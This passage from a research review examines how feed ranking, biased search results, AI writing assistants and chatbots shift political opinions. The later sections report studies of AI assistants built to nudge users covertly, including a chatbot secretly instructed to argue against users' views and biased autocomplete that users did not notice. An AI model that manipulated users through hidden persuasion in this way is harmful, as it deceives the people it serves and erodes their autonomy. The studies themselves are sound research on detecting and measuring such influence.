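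Other teams in the partnership changed one part of the feed at a time. One removed every reshared post, which cut untrustworthy news from 6.2% to 2.5% of what people saw. Another reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third and checked eight measures of attitudes. Neither team found a measurable effect on political attitudes, though people who saw no reshared posts may have learned less news.

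The newest of these studies, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), published in July, describes a trial that cut by about 70% what people saw from pages, groups, websites and accounts that repeatedly publish misinformation. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that the trial covered more than 15,000 users over three months and found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarization. The researchers found no effect even among the heaviest consumers of this material, which makes the result harder to dismiss on the grounds that the average user saw little of it to begin with. A misinformation researcher writing in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) calls these the most rigorous answers so far, but fears that technology companies will use them to clear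 themselves.

One reason for the difference from X may be that Facebook carries less politics, so a change in its ranking affects less political material. According to Iyer, links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook during the study period. Gauthier and colleagues classed about half of all posts on X as political. The definitions differ, since a post can be political without linking to news, but the gap is large.

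The Facebook comparison was also imperfect because some people who were switched to the chronological feed spent part of the time they saved on other platforms with recommender systems. Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

### The dispute over timing

Meta changed its algorithm during the experiment. Around the election, it introduced 63 emergency ("break-glass") measures to slow viral posts and make untrustworthy news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the experiment's published paper did not report these changes, which altered the feed of the control group, the people who kept the algorithm.

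Using a separate Meta dataset, they counted views of news from more than a thousand outlets. Untrustworthy outlets' share of these views fell by about 24% after the election and stayed low until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the 24% drop had applied throughout the experiment and only to the algorithmic feed, the gap without that drop would have been roughly 22%. This estimate is rough because the emergency period covered about half the experiment and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

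*Science*, which had published the paper, printed the criticism with an editorial. The editors wrote that the emergency measures might have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had already cautioned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta has maintained that neither the company nor its researchers had the power to restrict or tamper with the findings. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* notes that Meta has also cited the studies as evidence that its platforms sway politics less than many people assume. Michael Wagner, the independent academic who observed the partnership, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced their independence.

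The criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation more than it weakens the finding about opinions. An unusually mild algorithmic feed could have hidden an effect on polarization, but Bagchi and colleagues do not show that such an effect existed.

### Why switching an algorithm off can miss a lasting effect

All the Facebook and Instagram trials described so far took something away from people who had used the algorithm for years. On X, removing the algorithm didn't change opinions either, but adding it did. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference to the accounts people follow.

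A user might join a platform, see posts by three activists in her algorithmic feed, and follow them. Over the next year, her view of immigration hardens by four points on some scale. A researcher then switches half of all such users, including her, to a chronological feed. Her feed now shows only accounts she follows, but these include the three activists. Two months later, both groups are still four points from where they began, so the trial finds no difference between them. The trial correctly measures the effect of switching off the algorithm, but it can't show whether the algorithm caused the original four-point shift.

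This explanation fits the data from 2,387 participants who let the researchers see whom they followed on X. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. The researchers then calculated what each person's chronological feed would contain. Among those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. Returning to the "Following" tab would therefore not have restored their earlier feed. People who had switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts.

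There is also evidence that whom people follow matters. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports an experiment in which giving people an incentive to follow news accounts increased their knowledge and trust and made their beliefs more accurate.

In the table above, people who had switched the algorithm on scored 42.5 on Republican priorities after seven weeks, against 43.3 for those who had used it all along. On Zelensky the figures were 40.9% and 41.0%. These similar results are another hint that the algorithm had changed the long-term users' opinions earlier and that the change had lasted. But the match could be a coincidence, because people were not randomly assigned the feed they started on. Users of the chronological feed were older, more often white and more often college-educated, and had actively chosen it.

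Gauthier and colleagues reweighted their data to even out such differences, and switching the algorithm on still had a different effect from switching it off. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality. People who turn an algorithm off may care more about control, and may react differently when it comes back. The algorithmic feed was also the default, so many people who had it off at the start of the experiment had probably used it before. If its effects last, some of them should already have been present. The 2023 algorithm may have recommended different accounts from the version these people had left, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

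No one switched the algorithm on, switched it off again and then repeated the survey, so the study did not measure whether a change of opinion lasts. It does show that people keep following the accounts the feed led them to follow, even after they leave that feed, which makes a lasting change of opinion plausible.

Deactivation studies, which pay people to leave a platform, also remove the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook reduced polarization in a 2018 study. In the Meta partnership's deactivation study, thousands of people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook appeared to lower reported support for Trump, but the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because leaving a platform changes far more than which accounts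 a person follows.

### Posts that conflict with users' values

A company might answer that its algorithm only gives people more of what they like. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this claim with 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The users reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model trained on people's judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

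The researchers looked only at posts from accounts a person followed and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For you" feed. They compared the result with the person's own ranking of the 19 values, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

People's values correlated moderately with those expressed in posts from the accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values that X's algorithm promoted (−0.15). From the posts available, the algorithm tended to pick those expressing values the user cared about less. It favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules over posts about caring and concern for others. The conflict was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats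 (about −0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The evidence that X's ranking conflicted with users' values is therefore stronger for Democrats than for users in general.

Epstein and colleagues think replies are the likely cause. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. The formula that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply far more heavily than a like. Someone who argues with posts she dislikes could cause the algorithm to show her more of them.

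The evidence for this explanation is thin. It consists of 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up only 6.8% of such actions, or about 65 if that share applies to the same set. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, because the paper's figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

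X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, supports part of the explanation in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He confirms that the algorithm once favoured replies and that angry replies led people to see more infuriating posts. He also says that in July 2026 X gave predicted replies to friends' posts fifteen times the weight, and that this cut infuriating posts about tenfold. If he is right, the feed that Epstein and colleagues measured no longer exists in that form.

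The study did not test whether anyone's opinions changed, but it does weaken the defence that ranking only reflects users' preferences. An earlier experiment also weakens that defence. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that Twitter users only slightly preferred the posts its algorithm chose to those in a chronological feed. They did not prefer the political posts it chose, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side.

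### YouTube and TikTok

The evidence on YouTube mostly points to small effects, but much of it concerns use of the site rather than its ranking. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each study combined repeated surveys with records of participants' online activity. Using YouTube more was not associated with a significant decline in the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and the same held for Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. Following the same people over time removes many fixed differences between them, but their YouTube use was not randomly assigned. A recommender could also change what people care about without making them believe anything false.

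According to Gauthier and colleagues, earlier work on YouTube's recommender, including a 2024 study that used automated accounts, found little sign of filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own. Automated accounts are useful because a tester can give two of them the same history and then let only one follow the recommendations. Because the accounts have no opinions to change, these tests can show what a recommender offers but not whether it persuades anyone.

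TikTok is harder to test in the way Gauthier and colleagues tested X. Its main page depends so little on followed accounts that many users may not follow enough of them to fill a chronological feed. Moving these users to one would change nearly everything they see, so a tester could not tell whether an effect came from the ranking or from the loss of most of the videos. The explanation based on followed accounts may not apply to TikTok either, where a lasting effect would more likely work through the viewing history the algorithm uses to make its predictions. A useful trial might erase that history for a random group of users and leave the rest of the app unchanged.

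### What trials of individual users cannot see

Comparing users on ranked and chronological feeds cannot reveal how ranking changes what politicians write. Suppose politicians notice that insults reach more people than posts about policy, and start to write more insults. Trial participants who switch to a chronological feed will still see them, because the politicians are writing for the ranked feeds that everyone else uses, so the change affects both groups in the trial.

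Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has neglected the effect of ranking on what people post. In his account, people learn which messages ranking rewards, and the content available to everyone gradually changes. He thinks this explains how findings on short-term persuasion can be mixed while the risks to public debate as a whole are serious. His article is a commentary, not an experiment, but other work supports the first step of the argument. According to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a 2023 review, people want attention and status, so they repeat the behaviour that algorithms reward.

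The gap between the two questions is easy to write down. A trial of individual users measures

opinions with a ranked feed, while others have ranked feeds − opinions with a chronological feed, while others have ranked feeds

whereas someone deciding whether a platform should rank posts at all needs to know

opinions with a ranked feed, while others have ranked feeds − opinions with a chronological feed, while others have chronological feeds

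The second difference could be larger than the first if ranking has made posts nastier for everyone. It could also be smaller, because without ranking people might post more often to stay at the top of a chronological feed, and their posts might be no better.

Friends create the same problem on a smaller scale. Iyer notes that people with the chronological feed on Facebook still saw posts from friends who had the algorithmic one and may have found what they shared there. A tester can reduce this by assigning whole clusters of connected users, such as everyone at a university or in a town, to one feed. People who post mainly for that cluster then have a reason to adapt their posts to its feed. This makes the estimate less precise, because a trial of 200 towns has only 200 units to randomize, however many people live in them. National politicians will hardly change their style for a few towns,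 so even this design misses part of the effect.

### Choices for a tester

Whether a trial switches the algorithm on or off should depend on the question. A regulator who wants to know whether offering a chronological tab would undo an algorithm's effects needs a switch-off trial. A tester who wants to know how the algorithm initially affects people needs people it has not yet affected. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on existing users who had opted out. A company could do better by giving a random share of new accounts a chronological feed from the first day. If it later switched some of the other new accounts to that feed and surveyed everyone again, it would learn directly whether the effects last.

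Researchers found an effect on X after seven weeks but found none on Facebook after three months. Longer trials can catch slower changes, but more participants drop out and the company has more time to alter the algorithm. The 63 emergency measures of 2020 show why researchers need a dated record of every change to the ranking. Independent teams usually can't get one, and Gauthier and colleagues admit that X could have changed its algorithm during their study without their knowledge. Working with the company may give a team this record and a much larger sample, but the team gives up some control over its research questions.

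The result can depend on which outcomes a tester measures. A tester who had measured only party loyalty and affective polarization would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect. Questions about events in the news are more likely to detect a shift, but they go out of date, and asking many of them raises the risk of a false positive. With seven unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will show an effect by luck is about 30%. Gauthier and colleagues reduced this risk by registering their experiment publicly and combining their questions on policy and news into a single index.

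None of these measurements shows whether an influence was hidden. Participants in the X experiment knew which tab they were using, but they could have known this without realising that it was changing their views of Ukraine. The study by Epstein and colleagues suggests that people misjudge which values their feeds favour. On average, both Democrats and Republicans thought the algorithm favoured values a little like their own, but the measured correlation was negative for both groups.

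A tester can ask participants at the end whether their views on a topic have changed and what they think changed them. Asking earlier could make them watch for an influence. Both groups should get the same questions, because some people will report an influence even if nothing about their feed has changed. If one group's opinions have shifted but its members report a change no more often than the other group does, they probably did not notice the shift. Telling a random half of the participants about the suspected effect at the start would show whether knowing about the effect reduces it.

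## Measuring whether search results, writing suggestions and chatbots change opinions

A tester can isolate the effect of ranking more cleanly in a search engine than in a feed. Switching off a feed's algorithm changes which posts people see, who wrote them and how long people stay. With a search engine, a tester can give everyone the same pages and change only their order.

### Search results in a biased order

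The psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson used this design in five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015) reports that rankings favouring one candidate shifted the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. This is still called the search engine manipulation effect.

A later replication, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024), tested three topics unrelated to elections: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is useful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. Only people without strong opinions on the topic could take part. Participants read a short summary of each side, answered questions about their views, and then had up to 15 minutes to search on Kadoodle,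 an imitation of Google. In the experiment on AI, Kadoodle offered 30 real web pages, six to a screen. One group saw the pages most favourable to AI first, another saw the least favourable first, and a control group saw pages from the two sides alternately. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

Across the two biased groups, the number of people choosing the side their ranking favoured rose from 124 to 155. Epstein and Li report this as a shift of 25%, because the increase of 31 is a quarter of 124. But the two groups contained 246 people, so the favoured side's share rose about 13 percentage points, from 50% to 63%. The shifts for fracking (30.9%) and sexual orientation (17.8%) are calculated the same way. Epstein's own group sometimes doesn't distinguish a percentage increase from a share of voters. Its recent paper *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes the 2015 result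 as shifting the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. If half of them favoured the candidate to begin with, a 20% increase means a tenth of them changed sides.

The effect is still substantial. Based on average answers about AI on an 11-point scale, each biased order left people about 0.3 standard deviations from the control group, more than twice the shift from switching on X's algorithm.

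To avoid prompting participants, Epstein and Li asked only whether anything about the experiment had bothered them. In the AI experiment, 38.2% of the biased groups mentioned bias. The 2015 paper reports that a tester can mask the bias so that nobody shows any awareness of it. In one of that paper's experiments, with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% who noticed the bias shifted further than the rest. Noticing the bias may not have caused the larger shift, because participants weren't randomly assigned to notice it. Those who noticed may have read more of the results.

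Epstein's group explains the effect as a learned habit. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the right answer is nearly always at the top. People learn to trust the top result, and they still trust it when they ask a question that has no single right answer. The explanation is plausible, and it implies that search engines can mislead people because their top results are usually right.

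The finding has held up in repeated tests, though about half of the replications that Epstein and Li cite come from Epstein's own group. One of that group's studies, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, found that biased search results alone produced an increase of 44.1% for the favoured candidate. With an answer box added, the increase was 48.7%, a difference that chance could explain, but people who saw the box clicked on fewer results.

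These experiments mostly test undecided people who search once and answer questions straight afterwards. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) instead recruited only people with strong views and gave some of them results ranked against those views. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) had people make three searches and asked for their opinion after each. This design can show whether a balanced second page undoes the effect of a biased first one.

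### Whether Google uses the effect

Epstein also makes a much larger claim, which the experiments do not support. *Researchers claim that Google could 'rig the 2016 election'* (Addady, 2015) reported his conclusion that Google had the power to do so. Epstein later wrote in ProMarket that the company "has likely been determining the outcomes" of more than a quarter of the world's national elections.

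His argument rests on a calculation of how close an election must be for search rankings to decide it. Suppose a tenth of voters are undecided, use the internet and split evenly between two candidates. A ranking that increases one candidate's support among them by 25% raises her from 5% of all voters to 6.25% and lowers her rival from 5% to 3.75%. The ranking could then overturn any result closer than 2.5 points, and many elections are that close.

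The calculation assumes that the search engine consistently ranks one side's pages first, that undecided voters search for the candidates, and that nothing they see elsewhere cancels the effect. It estimates the possible effect of a biased ranking, but doesn't show that Google's ranking was biased. Showing that would take a large record of the results real voters saw and a defensible standard for an unbiased order. The standard is needed because one candidate's pages may rank higher when more people link to them.

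Epstein and Li point out that search results disappear once the user has seen them, so nobody can later check what a search engine showed before an election. They recommend permanent monitoring, which is good advice whether or not the accusation is true. They also argue that a dominant search engine could shift opinions through neglect, without anyone at the company intending it. That claim is easier to defend, but the size of any such effect in practice is just as unknown.

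### Suggestions that finish a sentence

Writing assistants offer people words to use as their own. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people to test whether biased suggestions change writers' opinions. They published the study in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

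In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. One group wrote without help. A second group wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. As people typed, it suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group got no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, so that the researchers could separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading new arguments. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about standardized tests, mixed with questions on unrelated subjects to disguise the study's purpose.

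People who had the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This last result is less certain, because people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the average writer in the control group. But it suggests that a company can't measure an assistant's influence by counting accepted words.

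In the second experiment, the researchers addressed doubts about the comparison between groups by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task and measuring how far each person's opinion moved. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, votes for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, made left-leaning suggestions on some topics and right-leaning ones on others. If someone began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", it might suggest that the penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

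According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. The researchers therefore had evidence, beyond the shift in opinions itself, that the influence was hidden in the ordinary sense of the word.

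In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work, since similar ones had helped against misinformation. Her co-author, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). Builders who plan to rely on a general notice may therefore need to do more. People may understand that an assistant is biased and still fail to correct for it, perhaps because no single suggestion looks wrong to them.

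The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the shift may not last. Naaman told Science News that flipping an election takes only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. For a biased writing assistant to do this, those people would have to use it to write about the election, and the shift would have to last until they voted.

### How suggestions enter a text

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues list several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. They did not design their experiments to distinguish between these explanations. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens while people write.

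Researchers asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant whose suggestions argued for one side. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed the session, paused it when a suggestion appeared and asked what the writer had been thinking. Several said they had been about to form a sentence of their own. One, a trained writer, said: "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The suggestions appeared after the writer had paused for a second or two, which is when writers tend to be looking for their next idea.

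Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than deciding what they think. Many accepted any suggestion that did not contradict their views. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Others reworded a suggestion or added an example from their own lives, usually keeping its main idea. Even those who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a reply to it. Most felt in control because they could delete anything, but they could choose only among the ideas the assistant offered, few of which supported the other side.

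Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. In the group whose assistant criticised social media, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the final essays. People who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it compared with people who had seen none. When the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times those of people who had seen none.

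Those odds probably overstate the influence, because the assistant based its suggestions on the text so far, so a person who had begun a sentence about bullying would get suggestions about bullying. The difference between groups in the earlier experiment is better evidence, because people were randomly given a critical or a favourable assistant. Those with the critical one wrote more about harms, and those with the favourable one wrote more about benefits. Bhat and colleagues used a strongly opinionated assistant on purpose, to make the process visible, and they warn that a neutral one may have weaker effects.

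The median writer took about a quarter of the essay from the assistant but finished only 10% sooner, because reading suggestions took up much of the time saved on typing.

### Readers who misjudge the writer

A writing assistant can also change how other people understand a writer's opinion, even if that opinion stays the same. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, using assistants that weren't told to take a side.

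In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political proposals, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

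Readers judged writers to be more extreme when they had used AI, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. They also judged them to be better educated and less angry. The distortion was greatest when the AI had only the writer's rating, but it remained when the AI rewrote a complete paragraph. It was similar across all three systems.

The writers could have corrected this, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, often saying it expressed their opinion better. Yet when the researchers asked them in general terms, most said they did not want AI to make their political views look more extreme.

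Röttger and colleagues tried three remedies. A pop-up telling writers about the distortion did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI's text. An instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced the apparent extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The third remedy generated several paragraphs and used a model trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the distortion to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The chosen paragraphs also had less of the clear, confident tone that writers had liked. A company that judges its assistant by how often people accept its text would therefore probably reject this remedy.

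The distortion may also affect readers' own views. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points more, out of 100, than paragraphs people had written alone. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had distorted most and disappeared where it had distorted least. Röttger and colleagues suggest that distortion itself makes the text more persuasive. But they also found that AI changed readers' impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so part of the advantage may come from comparing AI-assisted paragraphs with poorly written ones.

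Testing only the people who use an AI assistant would miss its effects on people who read what those users write. Someone who has never used an assistant may read a hundred AI-assisted comments in a week and conclude that the other side is more extreme than it is. Trials of individual users similarly miss how a feed affects politicians' posts.

### Chatbots that argue openly or by stealth

Most research on chatbots and opinion concerns open persuasion, in which people agree to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published a large study of this kind in *Science*, and Lin and colleagues published another, on dialogues with voters, in *Nature*. Such studies show that a chatbot can change political opinions in a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that long conversations packed with information were the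 most effective, but doubted whether people would put up with them outside a paid survey.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views through covert persuasion. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok had begun bringing up South African politics in unrelated conversations, which made it easier to imagine a company secretly changing its chatbot's instructions.

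The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and an app, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. They had about four weeks to get used to the service, and many brought over their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. They paid everyone who held at least ten conversations a week for the next eight weeks.

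- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where the subject fitted.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instructions.
- Another 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

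The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it comes up naturally when people talk about work or money. At the end, they measured support for it with three questions.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
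| Median words on basic income, per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |
| Seemed to be "trying to persuade" (SD above control group) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Seemed biased (SD above control group) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument. After five weeks, only a third had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This nearly doubled the share who had seen a mention, but four in ten never did. Overall, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

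The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that secret persuasion could drive customers away. The evidence is mixed, because the group sent about as many messages during the eight weeks as the control group and trusted the chatbot just as much, though they were also being paid to use it.

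Some features of the study probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Opinions on the chosen topic should move readily, and payments and suggested topics created extra opportunities for persuasion. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. Other features may have made persuasion harder. The instruction was restrained, the researchers had not trained the models to be more persuasive, and the chatbot did not draw on biased sources. Four weeks is also a short time to come to trust a chatbot. A company willing to risk discovery could argue more often and at greater length.

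The study did not follow people after the final survey. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. The study therefore can't show how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

### The effect on people the argument reached

The figure of 0.034 SD is an average for everyone in the stealth group, including those who never encountered the argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, Velez and colleagues divided it by the increase in exposure. They measured exposure as the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side. Assignment to the stealth group raised that share by 51 percentage points among people who took the final survey.

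effect on people reached = average effect ÷ increase in exposure = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The paper gives 0.068 because it used unrounded figures. The method assumes that the secret instructions changed opinions only through conversations that argued the intended side. Some conversations mentioned basic income without arguing that side, and if those changed anyone's opinion, the estimate is slightly wrong.

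This division helps explain why stealth changed opinions so much less than open argument. If everyone the argument reached had moved by 0.36 SD, the average for the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The actual average was less than a fifth of that. The gap between the two methods is roughly tenfold; a factor of about two comes from people who never encountered the argument, and a factor of about five from its weak effect on those who did.

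More exposure did not seem to shift opinions further. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark about basic income in a conversation about a household budget may be too slight to matter.

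The effect may also fade quickly. It averaged 0.099 SD among people whose conversations offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening within seven days. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so the difference is only weak evidence of fading.

### Detecting an effect this small

A company might want to check whether its own chatbot has an effect of 0.034 SD. The usual formula for two equal groups is

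people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)²

The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance, and 0.84 to an 80% probability of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.36 SD, the formula gives about 120 people per group. For 0.034 SD, it gives about 13,600 per group, or more than 27,000 in total. Detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes roughly a hundred times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

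The main comparison by Velez and colleagues was between 1,154 people in the stealth group and 1,412 in the other two groups, whose chatbots had been identical until the final conversation. Combining those two groups made the estimate slightly more precise, but asking participants about basic income six times before the experiment helped far more. Most of the variation in final answers came from existing differences, since people who strongly supported basic income in July usually still did in September. The researchers used the earlier answers to predict each person's final answer, then looked for the effect in the difference between the predicted and actual answers. They also randomized within blocks of 20 people with similar opinions and habits, so that the groups began nearly alike.

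With groups of this size and no earlier answers, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically throws off an estimate, would have been about 0.040 SD. The published figure is 0.018 SD, which implies that the adjustments removed roughly four fifths of the variation and reduced the number of people needed to about 2,800 per group.

Even this is about twice as many people as the study had. The researchers also used a one-sided test, as they had registered in advance. Such a test detects movement only towards the chatbot's side, so it needs fewer people. With it, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.045 SD, but only about a 60% chance of detecting one of 0.034 SD. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the reported one, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36 SD.

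A company with millions of users can easily assemble groups of 13,600, but it still has to survey them to learn their opinions. Repeated short surveys of fewer people may be cheaper than one survey of many, and they also show whether an effect is growing. Weekly surveys of the stealth group found no sign that the effect was growing.

### Why writing suggestions moved opinions more

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues found that writing one short essay with a biased assistant shifted people's opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of hidden influence shifted opinions by 0.05 points on a scale of the same length. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but the tenfold gap still needs an explanation. One open conversation about basic income moved people about as far as the single essay did.

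Much of the gap must come from the difference in tasks. The researchers told people to write about the death penalty or fracking, and the assistant's suggestions were about the same topic, so everyone in that group was thinking about the question when the biased text appeared. In the chatbot study, people chose what to talk about and seldom chose anything that led to the subject of basic income.

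A smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before the main experiment supports this explanation. They gave some participants a chatbot secretly instructed to defend social media's effects on mental health, and gave others a chatbot with balanced instructions. They then paid participants to discuss social media. The persuasion was still secret, but the topic was certain to come up, and opinions moved by 0.17 SD, five times the effect of stealth persuasion in ordinary use. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which let the chatbot argue at length instead of adding a sentence or two.

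People who wrote with the assistant changed their opinions more than people who read its arguments as a list, which suggests that putting an argument into an essay also has an effect. Users of the stealth chatbot didn't have to write about its remarks, so someone planning a budget could read the one about basic income and move on.

The timing of the surveys probably widened the gap further. The writers gave their opinions soon after finishing, while many chatbot users had last seen the argument weeks earlier. In the social media test, the effect fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks. Some of the shift measured after an essay could fade in the same way, and some may not be a change of opinion if people gave answers to match what they had just written.

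The writing experiments measure how a biased assistant affects someone writing about a political issue, while the chatbot experiment measures how secret instructions affect users in general, most of whom are doing something else. To compare the results fairly, a tester would need to know how often people write about politics with suggestions switched on. Half a point would be about 0.37 SD if answers varied as much as those on basic income. If one user in twenty wrote such a text in a given month, the average effect across all users would then be about 0.02 SD. That is smaller than the stealth effect, although the shift in each person affected would be several times larger than the stealth effect.

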